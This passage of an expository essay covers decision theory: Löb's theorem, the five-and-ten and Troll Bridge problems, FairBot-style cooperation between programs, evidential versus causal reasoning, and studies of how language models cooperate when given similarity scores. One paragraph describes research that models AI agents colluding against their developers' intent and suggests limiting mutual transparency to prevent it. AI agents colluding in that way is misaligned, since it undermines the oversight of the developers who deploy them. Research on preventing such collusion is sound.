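2. PA can verify any particular proof, so it also proves that L is provable. Putting the two together, it proves S.
3. So if L is provable, S is provable. The theorem assumes that PA proves "if S is provable, then S", so PA can conclude that if L is provable, then S.
4. That conclusion is L, so PA has now proved L.
5. PA can verify this proof too, so it proves that L is provable, and S follows by step 3.

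If S is "0 = 1", the statement "if S is provable, then S" means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and an agent that reasons in PA can't prove that its own reasoning is consistent. *Modal logic as a decision procedure for the PA provability predicate* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) states the theorem in plain English and in this notation.

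Suppose a program raises a robot's arm if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the arm will go up, and otherwise keeps the arm still. It follows from the program's code that if "the arm goes up" is provable, the arm goes up. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the arm goes up. The program finds that proof and raises the arm, which makes the forecast true.

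The same argument works even when the act is a bad one. In an example from *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, an agent chooses between drinking coffee, worth 1, and killing itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and to drink coffee otherwise. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that it will kill itself, so it does. The diagnosis is that proving you will do something is no reason to do it. Joyce made a similar point about the inference "I am likely to do this, so I should".

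### The five-and-ten problem

Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but a more sensible-looking program can contain it. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe, an agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about money. Its program has three instructions:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
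2. On finding a proof in which x is larger than y, take 5.
3. If the search ends without one, take 10.

The world is another short program, which gives the agent the amount it takes, either 5 or 10. If the agent's proof search is long enough, the agent takes 5, even though one would expect the search to find nothing in favour of 5 and the agent to take 10. Let P be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

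1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P. Since 5 is larger than 0, the agent takes 5.
3. The world pays it 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take 10. In logic, an "if" statement whose first part is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can establish this from the texts of the two programs.
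6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes 5.

The second half of P is true only because the agent never takes 10. PA also proves "if I take 10, I get 10", directly from the world's program. The two statements would contradict each other if the agent took 10, so together they imply that it doesn't. Proving P therefore amounts to proving "I will take 5", which makes the second instruction equivalent to the suicidal rule. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, but every step is valid, so more thought won't correct it.

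*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument treats "PA has a proof of P" as equivalent to "the agent's search finds one". Step 2 does assume that the first implies the second. But the argument still works for a search with a high enough limit if we use versions of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a given length. An agent with a low search limit takes the 10 dollars, so this agent does worse when it can search longer.

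The program also treats the two acts differently, since it takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant consider a fairer program that looks for any proof about what both acts pay and then takes the better act. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But replacing the world's program with a complicated one that pays the same makes the straightforward proof longer and hardly changes the spurious one, so the search can find the spurious proof first. The agent's choice then depends on how the world's program is written, even though the program behaves the same. This is an example of the problem jessicata raised for FDT about relying on proof alone.

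### Repairs, and a bridge that defeats them

Demski and Garrabrant think the problem often remains even though no real agent is certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%. And if an agent could take an action only because of a fault, it will judge the action by what happens to faulty machines. They give the example of a robot that always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. The robot may go left for that reason, without having learned anything about the path on the right.

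A more direct repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes that action. Suppose PA proved P in the five-and-ten problem. PA would then prove that the agent doesn't take 10, and the rule would make the agent take 10, so PA would have proved something false. Therefore, if PA's axioms are true, PA can't prove P.

Learning agents can instead use epsilon-exploration, which means occasionally acting at random to see what each act leads to. The agent mustn't be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and ignore what it learned from them. Even then, it may learn the wrong thing. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. An occasional random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict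 it or doesn't think a one-off lapse is worth punishing. The applicant could then learn that stealing is safe, even though an applicant who steals routinely won't get the job.

Troll Bridge is a problem that targets the chicken rule. Abram Demski presents it and credits it mostly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 0 if it stays off a bridge and 10 if it crosses safely. If it crosses for a stupid reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent has credence 1 in everything PA proves. If its credence that it will cross is 0, the chicken rule makes it cross, and the troll counts this as a stupid reason. Otherwise, the agent chooses the option with the higher expected utility. Let T be "if I cross, I get −10".

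1. Suppose T is provable. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off.
2. If it crosses anyway, it isn't because crossing looked better, so it must be because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if T is provable, T is true. PA can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves T.
5. The agent is now certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, and it stays off.

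The chicken rule would make the agent cross only if PA were inconsistent, and hardly anyone thinks it is. The agent can't rule this out, but surprisingly it doesn't weigh this tiny risk against the gain of 10. It is sure that the explosion would happen if it crossed, so it would stay off the bridge even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

Demski accepts that an agent that acts only on proofs is right not to trust a logic it can't prove consistent, but he rejects this defense for an agent that can weigh probabilities. He compares it to a chess player considering an odd move, who should work out the position it leads to rather than reject it because only a madman would play it. This seems right, and the agent at the bridge makes the same mistake as a follower of EDT who pays after getting the termite letter.

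Random exploration does not help either if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. One kind of learning agent can cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

### FairBot

Löb's theorem can also produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. If each program instead cooperates only with exact copies of itself, a trivial difference between the two makes both defect. If each simulates the other, neither finishes.

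*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA's axioms are true, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, most people's first guess is that both defect, since each waits for a proof about the other and neither makes the first move. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The derivation is short:

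1. From the programs, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, both A and B are then true. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate and get 3 points each under the earlier payoffs. The two FairBots don't have to be copies of each other. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different formal systems if those systems have enough in common.

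Mutual defection also looked self-consistent, and a small change to the program produces it. Suppose two programs each defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate. The derivation above still works with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so both programs defect and get 1 point each, even though they cooperate by default. An agent can therefore act on a forecast that depends on its own act without contradiction, but the forecast that comes true is the one its program tries to prove. Fixed-point decision theory would require the agent to compare the self-consistent forecasts and adopt the best. A proof search makes no such comparison, which is why the same theorem gives FairBot 3 points and costs the other agent 5 dollars.

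If FairBot plays one of these trusting programs and neither search has a limit, FairBot wins 5 to 0. To cooperate, FairBot would need a proof that the trusting program cooperates, which means a proof that PA can't prove FairBot's defection. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that anything is unprovable in PA would also prove PA consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. So FairBot finds no proof and defects. For the same reason, the trusting program can't prove that FairBot defects, so it cooperates.

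This argument changes when the proof search is limited, because PA can prove that a limited search fails without proving its own consistency. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Jin, 2026) specifies a proof system for programs with limited resources, resolves an open problem about this pair (called DupocBot and CupodBot in the paper), and formalises the framework in the proof checker Lean 4.

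### Unconditional opponents

FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 3 points instead of the 5 it would have gotten by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, and illustrate why with a joke about the common cold. If you have a cold, you can stay at home or go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

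Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things: that its opponent cooperates with it, and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For the second proof it may use PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't establish that about itself. The two programs make these choices:

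| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they couldn't find a satisfying definition of "best" that excludes such opponents. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot can show that they will stick to an outcome, but this doesn't settle which outcome to choose.

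### Finding the proof in time

A real program can't search forever. Barasz and colleagues describe a FairBot that checks every proof up to some length N and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. With a large enough N, two such programs still cooperate. But the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with N. There are about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> strings of up to 100 binary digits, and an interesting proof is much longer.

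cousin_it (2026), in *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time*, proposes that the programs build the proof they need instead of searching for it. The difficulty is that the proof has to justify all the steps that went into building it, and so seems to have to contain itself. In cousin_it's construction, a helper program first writes a short proof that if the helper does its job, the main program will too. A second program runs the helper, records every step, and turns the record into a proof that the helper did its job. The two proofs together give the result. The record is long, but the code that produces it needs only a short, general justification, so nothing has to fit inside itself.

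Unlike a full search, this method can fail if someone rewrites one of the programs in an equivalent form. cousin_it suggests that agents who want to cooperate could publish partial proofs about themselves for others to use. On this view, the agents first settle on a joint plan by some other means, and the proof is only a "handshake" that assures each agent that the others will follow it. The search would then not determine which forecast comes true, but this leaves the choice of plan unexplained.

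Another approach replaces Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* favours a FairBot that reasons roughly, "if you would cooperate when I hypothetically cooperate, then I really will". It relies on a result called Payor's lemma, under which PA proves S whenever it proves

$$\Box(\Box S \to S) \to S$$

Each program cooperates if it can prove that provable mutual cooperation implies actual mutual cooperation. If S is the statement "we both cooperate", the programs satisfy the lemma's condition, so they cooperate. The proof of the lemma doesn't need a self-referential sentence like L.

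### Searching for both kinds of proof

FairBot and PrudentBot need a proof to cooperate but defect by default. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, by transhumanist_atom_understander, mainly criticises this "otherwise" branch, partly because a real search needs an arbitrary point at which to give up. Another problem is that an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate with anyone. This matters because agents can't rule out the inconsistent case by proving that PA is consistent, and Troll Bridge shows how an agent's behaviour in that case can distort its reasoning about ordinary acts.

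The proposed fix is for the program to go through the proofs in order and act on the first proof it finds of either "I should cooperate" or "I should defect". If PA were inconsistent, the outcome would depend on the search order instead of always being cooperation. If neither proof exists, the program runs forever.

The first attempt, in November 2026, failed. The program cooperated with a copy of itself, but its condition for defecting could be met only if Peano arithmetic was inconsistent, so it ran forever against DefectBot.

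A second version followed in December. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, gives the program these conditions:

- "I should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates.
- "I should defect" means that a proof of the opponent's defection comes before any proof of the program's own defection.

This program defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot and with its own copy. The proof that it cooperates with its copy again uses Löb's theorem, together with a lemma that Anthropic's model Claude found after the author's own software timed out. The new design thus removes the default and keeps the cooperation, but it still doesn't exploit CooperateBot. The author found the two conditions by brute force and has no rationale for them, so it is hard to tell whether they would work in other games.

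### Opponents who can see only part of the code

Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because their result is about programs that exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations, whereas people can read each other only slightly.

Jin extends the theory to programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that could persist in equilibrium, where no program gains by changing its strategy alone. It also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model in which more successful strategies spread. Jin uses cooperation in these experiments to represent collusion between AI agents whose developers need them not to collude, so limiting what such agents know about one another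 may help prevent it.

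## How much your choice tells you about another's

FairBot and similar programs cooperate because they can prove what another program will do. Most agents can't read each other's code, and few meet an exact copy of themselves, but they may know they resemble another agent, such as a colleague with the same training or an AI agent built on the same language model. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist treats this resemblance as irrelevant, while for a follower of EDT, the right choice depends on how strongly her own choice is evidence of the other player's.

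### How strong the link must be

Let a be her credence that the other player cooperates given that she cooperates, and b her credence that the other cooperates given that she defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0,

$$EU_E(\text{cooperate}) = 3a \qquad EU_E(\text{defect}) = 5b + (1-b) = 1 + 4b$$

She cooperates when 3a is greater than 1 + 4b. If a match is equally likely whether she cooperates or defects, she cooperates when the probability of a match is above 5/7, the same threshold as in the twin case.

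The other player may be more likely to match her choice when she cooperates than when she defects, or the reverse. Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if she cooperates, and b the probability that the other player cooperates if she defects. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 3, so she should defect. If a is 0.4 and b is 0, the gap between them is the same, but cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting only 1, so she should cooperate. If b is 0.5 or more, she should defect however large a is.

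This makes a phrase like "70% similar" ambiguous. If it means that the two players match 70% of the time whatever she does, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.2. But it could also mean that the other player has a 70% chance of following the same reasoning to the same act and a 30% chance of deciding independently. If independent players always defect, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 1. If they always cooperate, the values are 3 and 2.2. On this reading she should cooperate in both cases, and the threshold for cooperating lies between a 1/3 and a 1/2 chance of shared reasoning, depending on how independent players act.

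A much weaker link is enough when she has little to lose. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, describe a small Newcomb problem with 50 dollars in the open box. The closed box holds 1,000 dollars if a personality test she took two days ago marked her as a one-boxer. Under EDT she leaves the 50 dollars if taking one box, rather than both, raises her credence in the full box by more than 5 percentage points. A test that is right 60% of the time gives a difference of 20. (They still think she should take both boxes.)

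### Where the probabilities come from

An agent who has no idea how often people like her cooperate might treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she starts out thinking every rate of cooperation is equally likely, the standard calculation gives the other player a probability of cooperating of a = 2/3 if she cooperates and b = 1/3 if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting about 2.3, so the link between their choices is too weak to make cooperating the better option.

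Her own choice also tells her less about others as she learns more about them. Suppose she has already watched eight players like her, of whom four cooperated. Her own choice adds one more observation, so her estimate of the chance that another such player cooperates is 6/11 if she cooperates and 5/11 if she defects. Psychologists use the term "false consensus effect" for the tendency to think one's own preferences are typical. A little of this is sound reasoning, but someone with good data about others should hardly rely on it.

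The link between two agents' choices is more durable when it comes from a shared decision process. Two copies of a program given the same input will make the same choice, however many other programs an agent has watched. The cases between these extremes are difficult because the two agents share only some causes of their behaviour, and it isn't clear whether those causes still connect their choices once an agent starts thinking about the causes.

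### The tickle defence

Critics of EDT long relied on a hypothetical case called the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is then evidence that a person will get cancer, so EDT seems to imply that a woman who enjoys smoking should quit, even though quitting would not lower her risk.

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by asking how the lesion makes people smoke. Presumably it gives them an urge, or "tickle", and a woman deciding whether to smoke can tell whether she has it. Once she knows whether she has the urge, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

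Suppose half the population has a strong urge to smoke. Of these people, 80% have the lesion and 90% smoke. In the other half, 10% have the lesion and 10% smoke. Within each half, smokers and non-smokers have the lesion equally often. A woman who feels the urge therefore has an 80% chance of having the lesion whether or not she smokes, so EDT permits her to smoke. Smoking would look like strong evidence of the lesion to someone who looked only at the whole population, where 73% of smokers have it, compared with 17% of non-smokers.

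Ahmed's version of the defence requires that the common cause affect an agent's choice only through her current desires and beliefs, and that she know these well enough for the choice to reveal nothing more about them. The first condition fails if the cause also affects how she reasons from her desires and beliefs to an act. People don't always meet the second, since they can be wrong about why they want something.

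The defence can remove much of the correlation between ordinary people's choices. If two sisters tend to cooperate because both are generous, and one already knows how generous she is, she may learn nothing new about her sister from her own choice. But a near-copy may know exactly what she wants and what the payoffs are without knowing what her reasoning will lead her to choose. When she finds out, she also learns something about the other copy's reasoning. Ahmed therefore thinks that medical cases like the lesion fail to separate EDT from CDT, but that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players can.

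Eells also developed a version in which the agent considers her own tentative decision. If she knows she is leaning towards cooperating, a late switch to defecting might seem to give her no evidence about the other player, and EDT would then favour the switch. This is plausible if the "other player" is a personality test from two days ago, which could have detected her leanings but hardly a last-minute change of mind. The argument fails against a near-copy, who is leaning the same way and will consider the same switch for the same reasons.

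### Whether anything makes the credence correct

Suppose Alice and Bob have each other's source code but no time to run it. Alice sees that the programs have a similar structure and becomes 80% confident that they will make the same choice. It is hard to say what would make 80% the right figure. If she cooperates, she learns what Bob did, which is some evidence about a, but she can't test her value of b because she didn't defect.

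Two reasoners could therefore agree on every mathematical fact they can check and still disagree about b forever. For example, Alice considers binding herself to a cooperative rule but decides against it because, using her rules of thumb, she expects Bob to exploit it. Bob, using his own, believes he would have cooperated in return. Both defect, and neither has made a prediction that turned out false. Talking might not help, because "I'll cooperate if you do" is another output of Alice's program, and Bob has to use his rules of thumb to work out what it implies. On this view, the correlation depends on the beliefs of whoever is reasoning about the programs, and facts about the programs alone don't settle it.

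The argument is right about a single choice, but it doesn't make such credences useless. Someone who takes the train never learns how long the drive would have taken that morning, but she can ask people who drove. Similarly, Alice can look at other pairs of programs that resemble each other about as much as she and Bob do. If some of the first programs cooperated and others defected, she can count how often the second program cooperated in each case. The counts are facts, so people can disagree only about which pairs are similar enough to include.

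The records have to be varied, though. If every pair defects, the choices match perfectly, but Alice learns nothing about a. She could go on defecting because she thinks a is low, much as an agent following fixed-point decision theory can stay convinced that she can't move her arm. Random experiments don't help much, because if a coin toss makes Alice cooperate, her act no longer comes from the reasoning she shares with Bob, and his response doesn't show what he does when that reasoning leads to cooperation. Her credence is well supported if Bob is a near-copy or if she has records of many similar pairs, but much less so if nobody has ever observed an agent like Bob.

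### Links without causes

A causal decision theorist doesn't need a or b to choose in the prisoner's dilemma. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper argue that causal decision theory can still use some correlations that aren't causal. Their example is entangled particles, whose measured properties match in ways that no signal between them explains. In one experiment, two distant devices each have three settings and display "yes" or "no". When the settings differ, the displays agree only 25% of the time, so a bet on agreement that pays 2 has an expected value of 0.5, while a bet on disagreement that pays 1 has an expected value of 0.75.

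Ahmed argued that followers of CDT can't use the 25% figure if they believe the devices have no causal influence on each other. Koberinski and colleagues reply that "cause" in CDT always stood in for physical dependence, and that quantum physicists have discovered dependences that aren't causal. This seems a good answer for the devices, but it doesn't support cooperating with a near-copy. In the devices' case, the correlation is between two displays, and the bettor's choice isn't evidence about either.

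Another of Ahmed's bets is harder for CDT to handle. An agent can raise her arm or keep it down. She is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does. Let P be the proposition that they determine that she will keep it down. Her payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | 10 | −1 |
| She keeps it down | 1 | −10 |

She can't influence the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same credence p in P for both acts. Raising her arm is worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10, so CDT recommends raising it. But the payoffs of 10 and −10 can't occur, because P is false if she raises her arm and true if she keeps it down. She therefore loses 1 by raising it and wins 1 by keeping it down.

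### When the past already settles the choice

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees with Ahmed about this bet and with two-boxers about some versions of Newcomb's problem. Kment proposes holding fixed every fact that the decision can't influence, including the past and the laws, and assessing each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. Raising the arm is compatible with them only if P is false, so its value is −1. Keeping the arm down has a value of 1.

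The rule that an agent should follow then depends on whether she thinks the facts outside her influence already settle her act. If she is sure they do, she should follow EDT. If she is sure they don't, she should follow CDT. If she is unsure, she should take a weighted average:

$$U(A) = w_A\, EU_E(A \mid \text{settled}) + (1 - w_A)\, EU_C(A \mid \text{not settled})$$

The weight w<sub>A</sub> is her credence that her act is settled, on the assumption that A is compatible with the facts she can't influence.

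This makes her act credence matter, because if the facts already settle what she will do, only the act she will perform is compatible with them. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, with the usual 99% accurate predictor, she thinks it equally likely that her act is settled and that it isn't, and has credence 0.5 that she will take one box. The weight is then 1/3 for each act. Taking one box is worth about $663,000 and taking both about $338,000.

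But as she becomes certain that she will take one box, the weight for taking both falls to 0. She then assesses taking both by CDT alone, and it looks better by 1,000. So one-boxing isn't ratifiable for her, although it looked far better while she was undecided. Kment doesn't claim to solve the problems that Egan and others have raised about unstable choices, and the weighted average seems to raise some of them too.

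Kment's rule also disagrees with EDT in a case with three possible situations. An agent must assert or deny a deterministic law L, and she gets 1 point if what she says is true. Her credences are:

- 60% that L is true and, together with the past, makes her deny it
- 10% that L is true and, together with the past, makes her assert it
- 30% that L is false and nothing settles what she says, with a 1/7 chance that she asserts it

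She is 70% confident of L, and neither act is evidence for or against it, so according to EDT she should assert it. According to Kment, she should ignore any situation in which she couldn't perform the act she is assessing. For asserting L, only the 10% and 30% cases remain, and her chance of being right is 1/4. For denying it, the 60% and 30% cases remain, and her chance is 1/3. On Kment's view, then, she should deny the law even though she thinks it is probably true.

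Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but of the people in her position who assert L, 70% are right, compared with 30% of those who deny it. Anyone persuaded by the track record of one-boxers will probably be persuaded by this one too.

For similar agents, the proposal makes the value of cooperating depend on physics. Under it, two copies of a deterministic program should take full account of their correlation, but two people whose choices match just as often should ignore it if they are sure that nothing in the past settles their choices. A defender can say that each person could have chosen differently with the whole past unchanged, and that the other's choice would then have stayed the same. It is still strange that the players would need to know whether determinism is true before deciding whether to cooperate.

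### Equilibria for players whose choices are linked

The other player is also trying to work out what the resemblance implies, so the two players' beliefs and choices must be consistent with each other. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

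Wolfgang Spohn, whose early work denied that deliberating agents have act credences, later proposed dependency equilibria. These assign a joint probability to each pair of acts, which determines how likely either player's act is given the other's. In equilibrium, every act with positive probability is at least as good, by EDT's standard, as any alternative. Suppose the players both cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. Each player then expects 3 given that she cooperates and 1 given that she defects. Defecting is worse, so an equilibrium can't give it positive probability. As the 0.01 shrinks to 0, the limit is an equilibrium in which both cooperate.

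Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because the players may believe that one player's rare cooperation is no evidence of what the other will do. The definition allows both outcomes and doesn't specify which dependence the players should believe in. Economists have introduced a closely related idea, evidential equilibria, to describe how people actually play. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that Spohn goes further and argues that playing this way is rational.

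Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, measure the dependence with one number, s, the probability that if one player changes her strategy, the other makes the same change. Otherwise the other player carries on as before. If both have been cooperating and she switches to defecting, her expected payoff is 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s), or 5 − 4s. This is no better than the 3 she gets when both cooperate if s is at least 1/2.

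She could also make a smaller change, such as defecting one time in a hundred. She gains 0.02 on average if the other player doesn't follow, and loses about 0.01 if the other does. The change raises her expected payoff unless s is at least 2/3, so complete cooperation is stable only at or above that value. Complete defection is stable only if s is at most 1/4. Between these values, each player cooperates in equilibrium with probability (4s − 1)/(1 + s), which is 2/3 when s is 1/2. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Kundu and colleagues use, defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does, and the players switch from defection to cooperation at s = 1/2.

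They also prove that, for two players, an equilibrium falls short of the best common strategy by at most 1 − s times the range of possible payoffs. But some games, such as a variant of rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium of this kind for any s strictly between 0 and 1. They offer the idea mainly as a description of how language models behave, and accept that a causal decision theorist would reject it as advice.

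### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues try to derive the link between agents' choices from how an agent learns, instead of starting with a given similarity score. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" have credences about whole universes that include themselves, whereas most theories of learning agents separate the agent from the environment she tries to predict. Embedded agents therefore predict their own actions along with everything else. When such an agent finds herself inclined to cooperate, she can become more confident that she is in a universe where agents like her cooperate.

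They call two agents functionally similar if their policies share information. The usual measure is Shannon's mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If two players are each equally likely to cooperate or defect and their choices always match, learning one choice reveals the other, and the mutual information between the choices is 1 bit. If they match 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits. If they are independent, it is 0.

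Mutual information doesn't show that an agent should cooperate. A player who always does the opposite of what she does also shares 1 bit with her, and she should defect against that player. Mutual information is 0 if she is certain what both of them will do. She can therefore use functional similarity only if she has less than certain credences about her own acts, and Spohn and Levi said a deliberating agent can't have such credences.

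Two agents can also count as similar if one program that describes both is shorter than two separate programs combined. Meulemans and colleagues consider an agent who starts with a Solomonoff prior, which gives more credence to universes that shorter programs can describe. A universe with two similar agents needs a shorter program than one with two dissimilar agents, because the program can reuse part of the code. They prove that an agent with this prior always starts with positive mutual information between her policy and her environment.

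This partly answers the worry that a and b depend only on the reasoner's habits, because agents who favour simple descriptions share a reason to expect similar agents to act alike. But the length of a description depends on the programming language, and "some positive information" may be far too little to reach a threshold such as 5/7.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to her beliefs about the universe, including how she and the others are linked. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is best given the true similarities between the agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each initially gives some credence to the universe she is actually in. They also construct a set of possible universes for which this condition holds.

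Experience makes the agents' predictions about what happens accurate, but two agents who always defect get little evidence about what would have happened if they had cooperated. A subjective equilibrium can rest on a mistaken belief about what cooperating would lead to, and Alice and Bob could be in such an equilibrium.

### What language models do with a similarity score

Language models are a natural test, since many of them share training data and some agents run on the very same model. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told them to maximise their own points. The prompt added that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, and that the other agent had seen the same information. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten answers at each level. (An earlier prompt said only "you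 are X% similar to your opponent", and the models interpreted it in at least three incompatible ways.)

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, an old model, chose more or less at random throughout. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate then fell back to 0.

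The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. At 40% similarity, Qwen assumed that an agent who didn't copy it would defect, which puts the threshold for cooperating at 50%. It valued cooperating at 0.8 and defecting at 1, so it defected. In one answer at 80%, Claude assumed that an agent who didn't match it would do the opposite, which puts the threshold at 75%. It valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, so it cooperated. At 100%, Claude instead reasoned, as a causal decision theorist could in reply to Hofstadter, that both players would see that defecting was better whatever the other did, and would therefore both defect.

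Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the models' reasoning. Appeals to the symmetry between the players became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' combined payoff was rare. The models mostly cooperated because they thought it would earn them more points. They also responded to changes in the payoffs roughly as this reasoning would suggest. When cooperation gave the other player 3 extra points, the calculated threshold fell to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost always at scores between 10% and 30%.

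Other results fit a calculation less well. When the prompt gave the agents' difference (such as "20% different") instead of their similarity ("80% similar"), Claude defected at every level, and Gemma cooperated only at 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

The most worrying result is that Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose even in some trials where the prompt described it as a comparison of the agents' random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely discounted these scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. EDT doesn't support cooperating more because of such a score, since matching coin tosses are no evidence of how another agent reasons.

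Even a meaningless similarity score can become accurate if players act on it. If two copies of Gemini both see "90% similar" and both cooperate because of it, their choices match, as a real forecast of similarity would have predicted. The same score would mislead Gemini against GPT-5.4 mini, which would defect and get 3 points while Gemini got none.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for five of the models from their answers to existing tests. When the scores measured how often two models agreed on moral questions, the models earned an average of 1.73 points each, where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation 2. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the models agreed much less and the average was 1.02. But when each model judged the similarity by reading the other's answers and explanations on the exam, cooperation became more likely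 and the average rose to 1.62.

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (2026) that agents built on foundation models settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. These agents get no similarity score and have to infer how alike they are from past interactions. Meulemans and colleagues explain the result by the embedded equilibrium, in which an agent's inclination to cooperate while planning is evidence that a similar partner will cooperate. Experiments by Kundu and colleagues suggest that this explanation won't hold for every model, since GPT-5.4 mini ignored even a similarity score of 100%.

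### What language models say about decision theory

Asking a model which theory it favours is easier than observing its choices. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for this purpose. A team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created the benchmark DTBench, which has 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can reason about these problems. The other 130 ask about its attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box.

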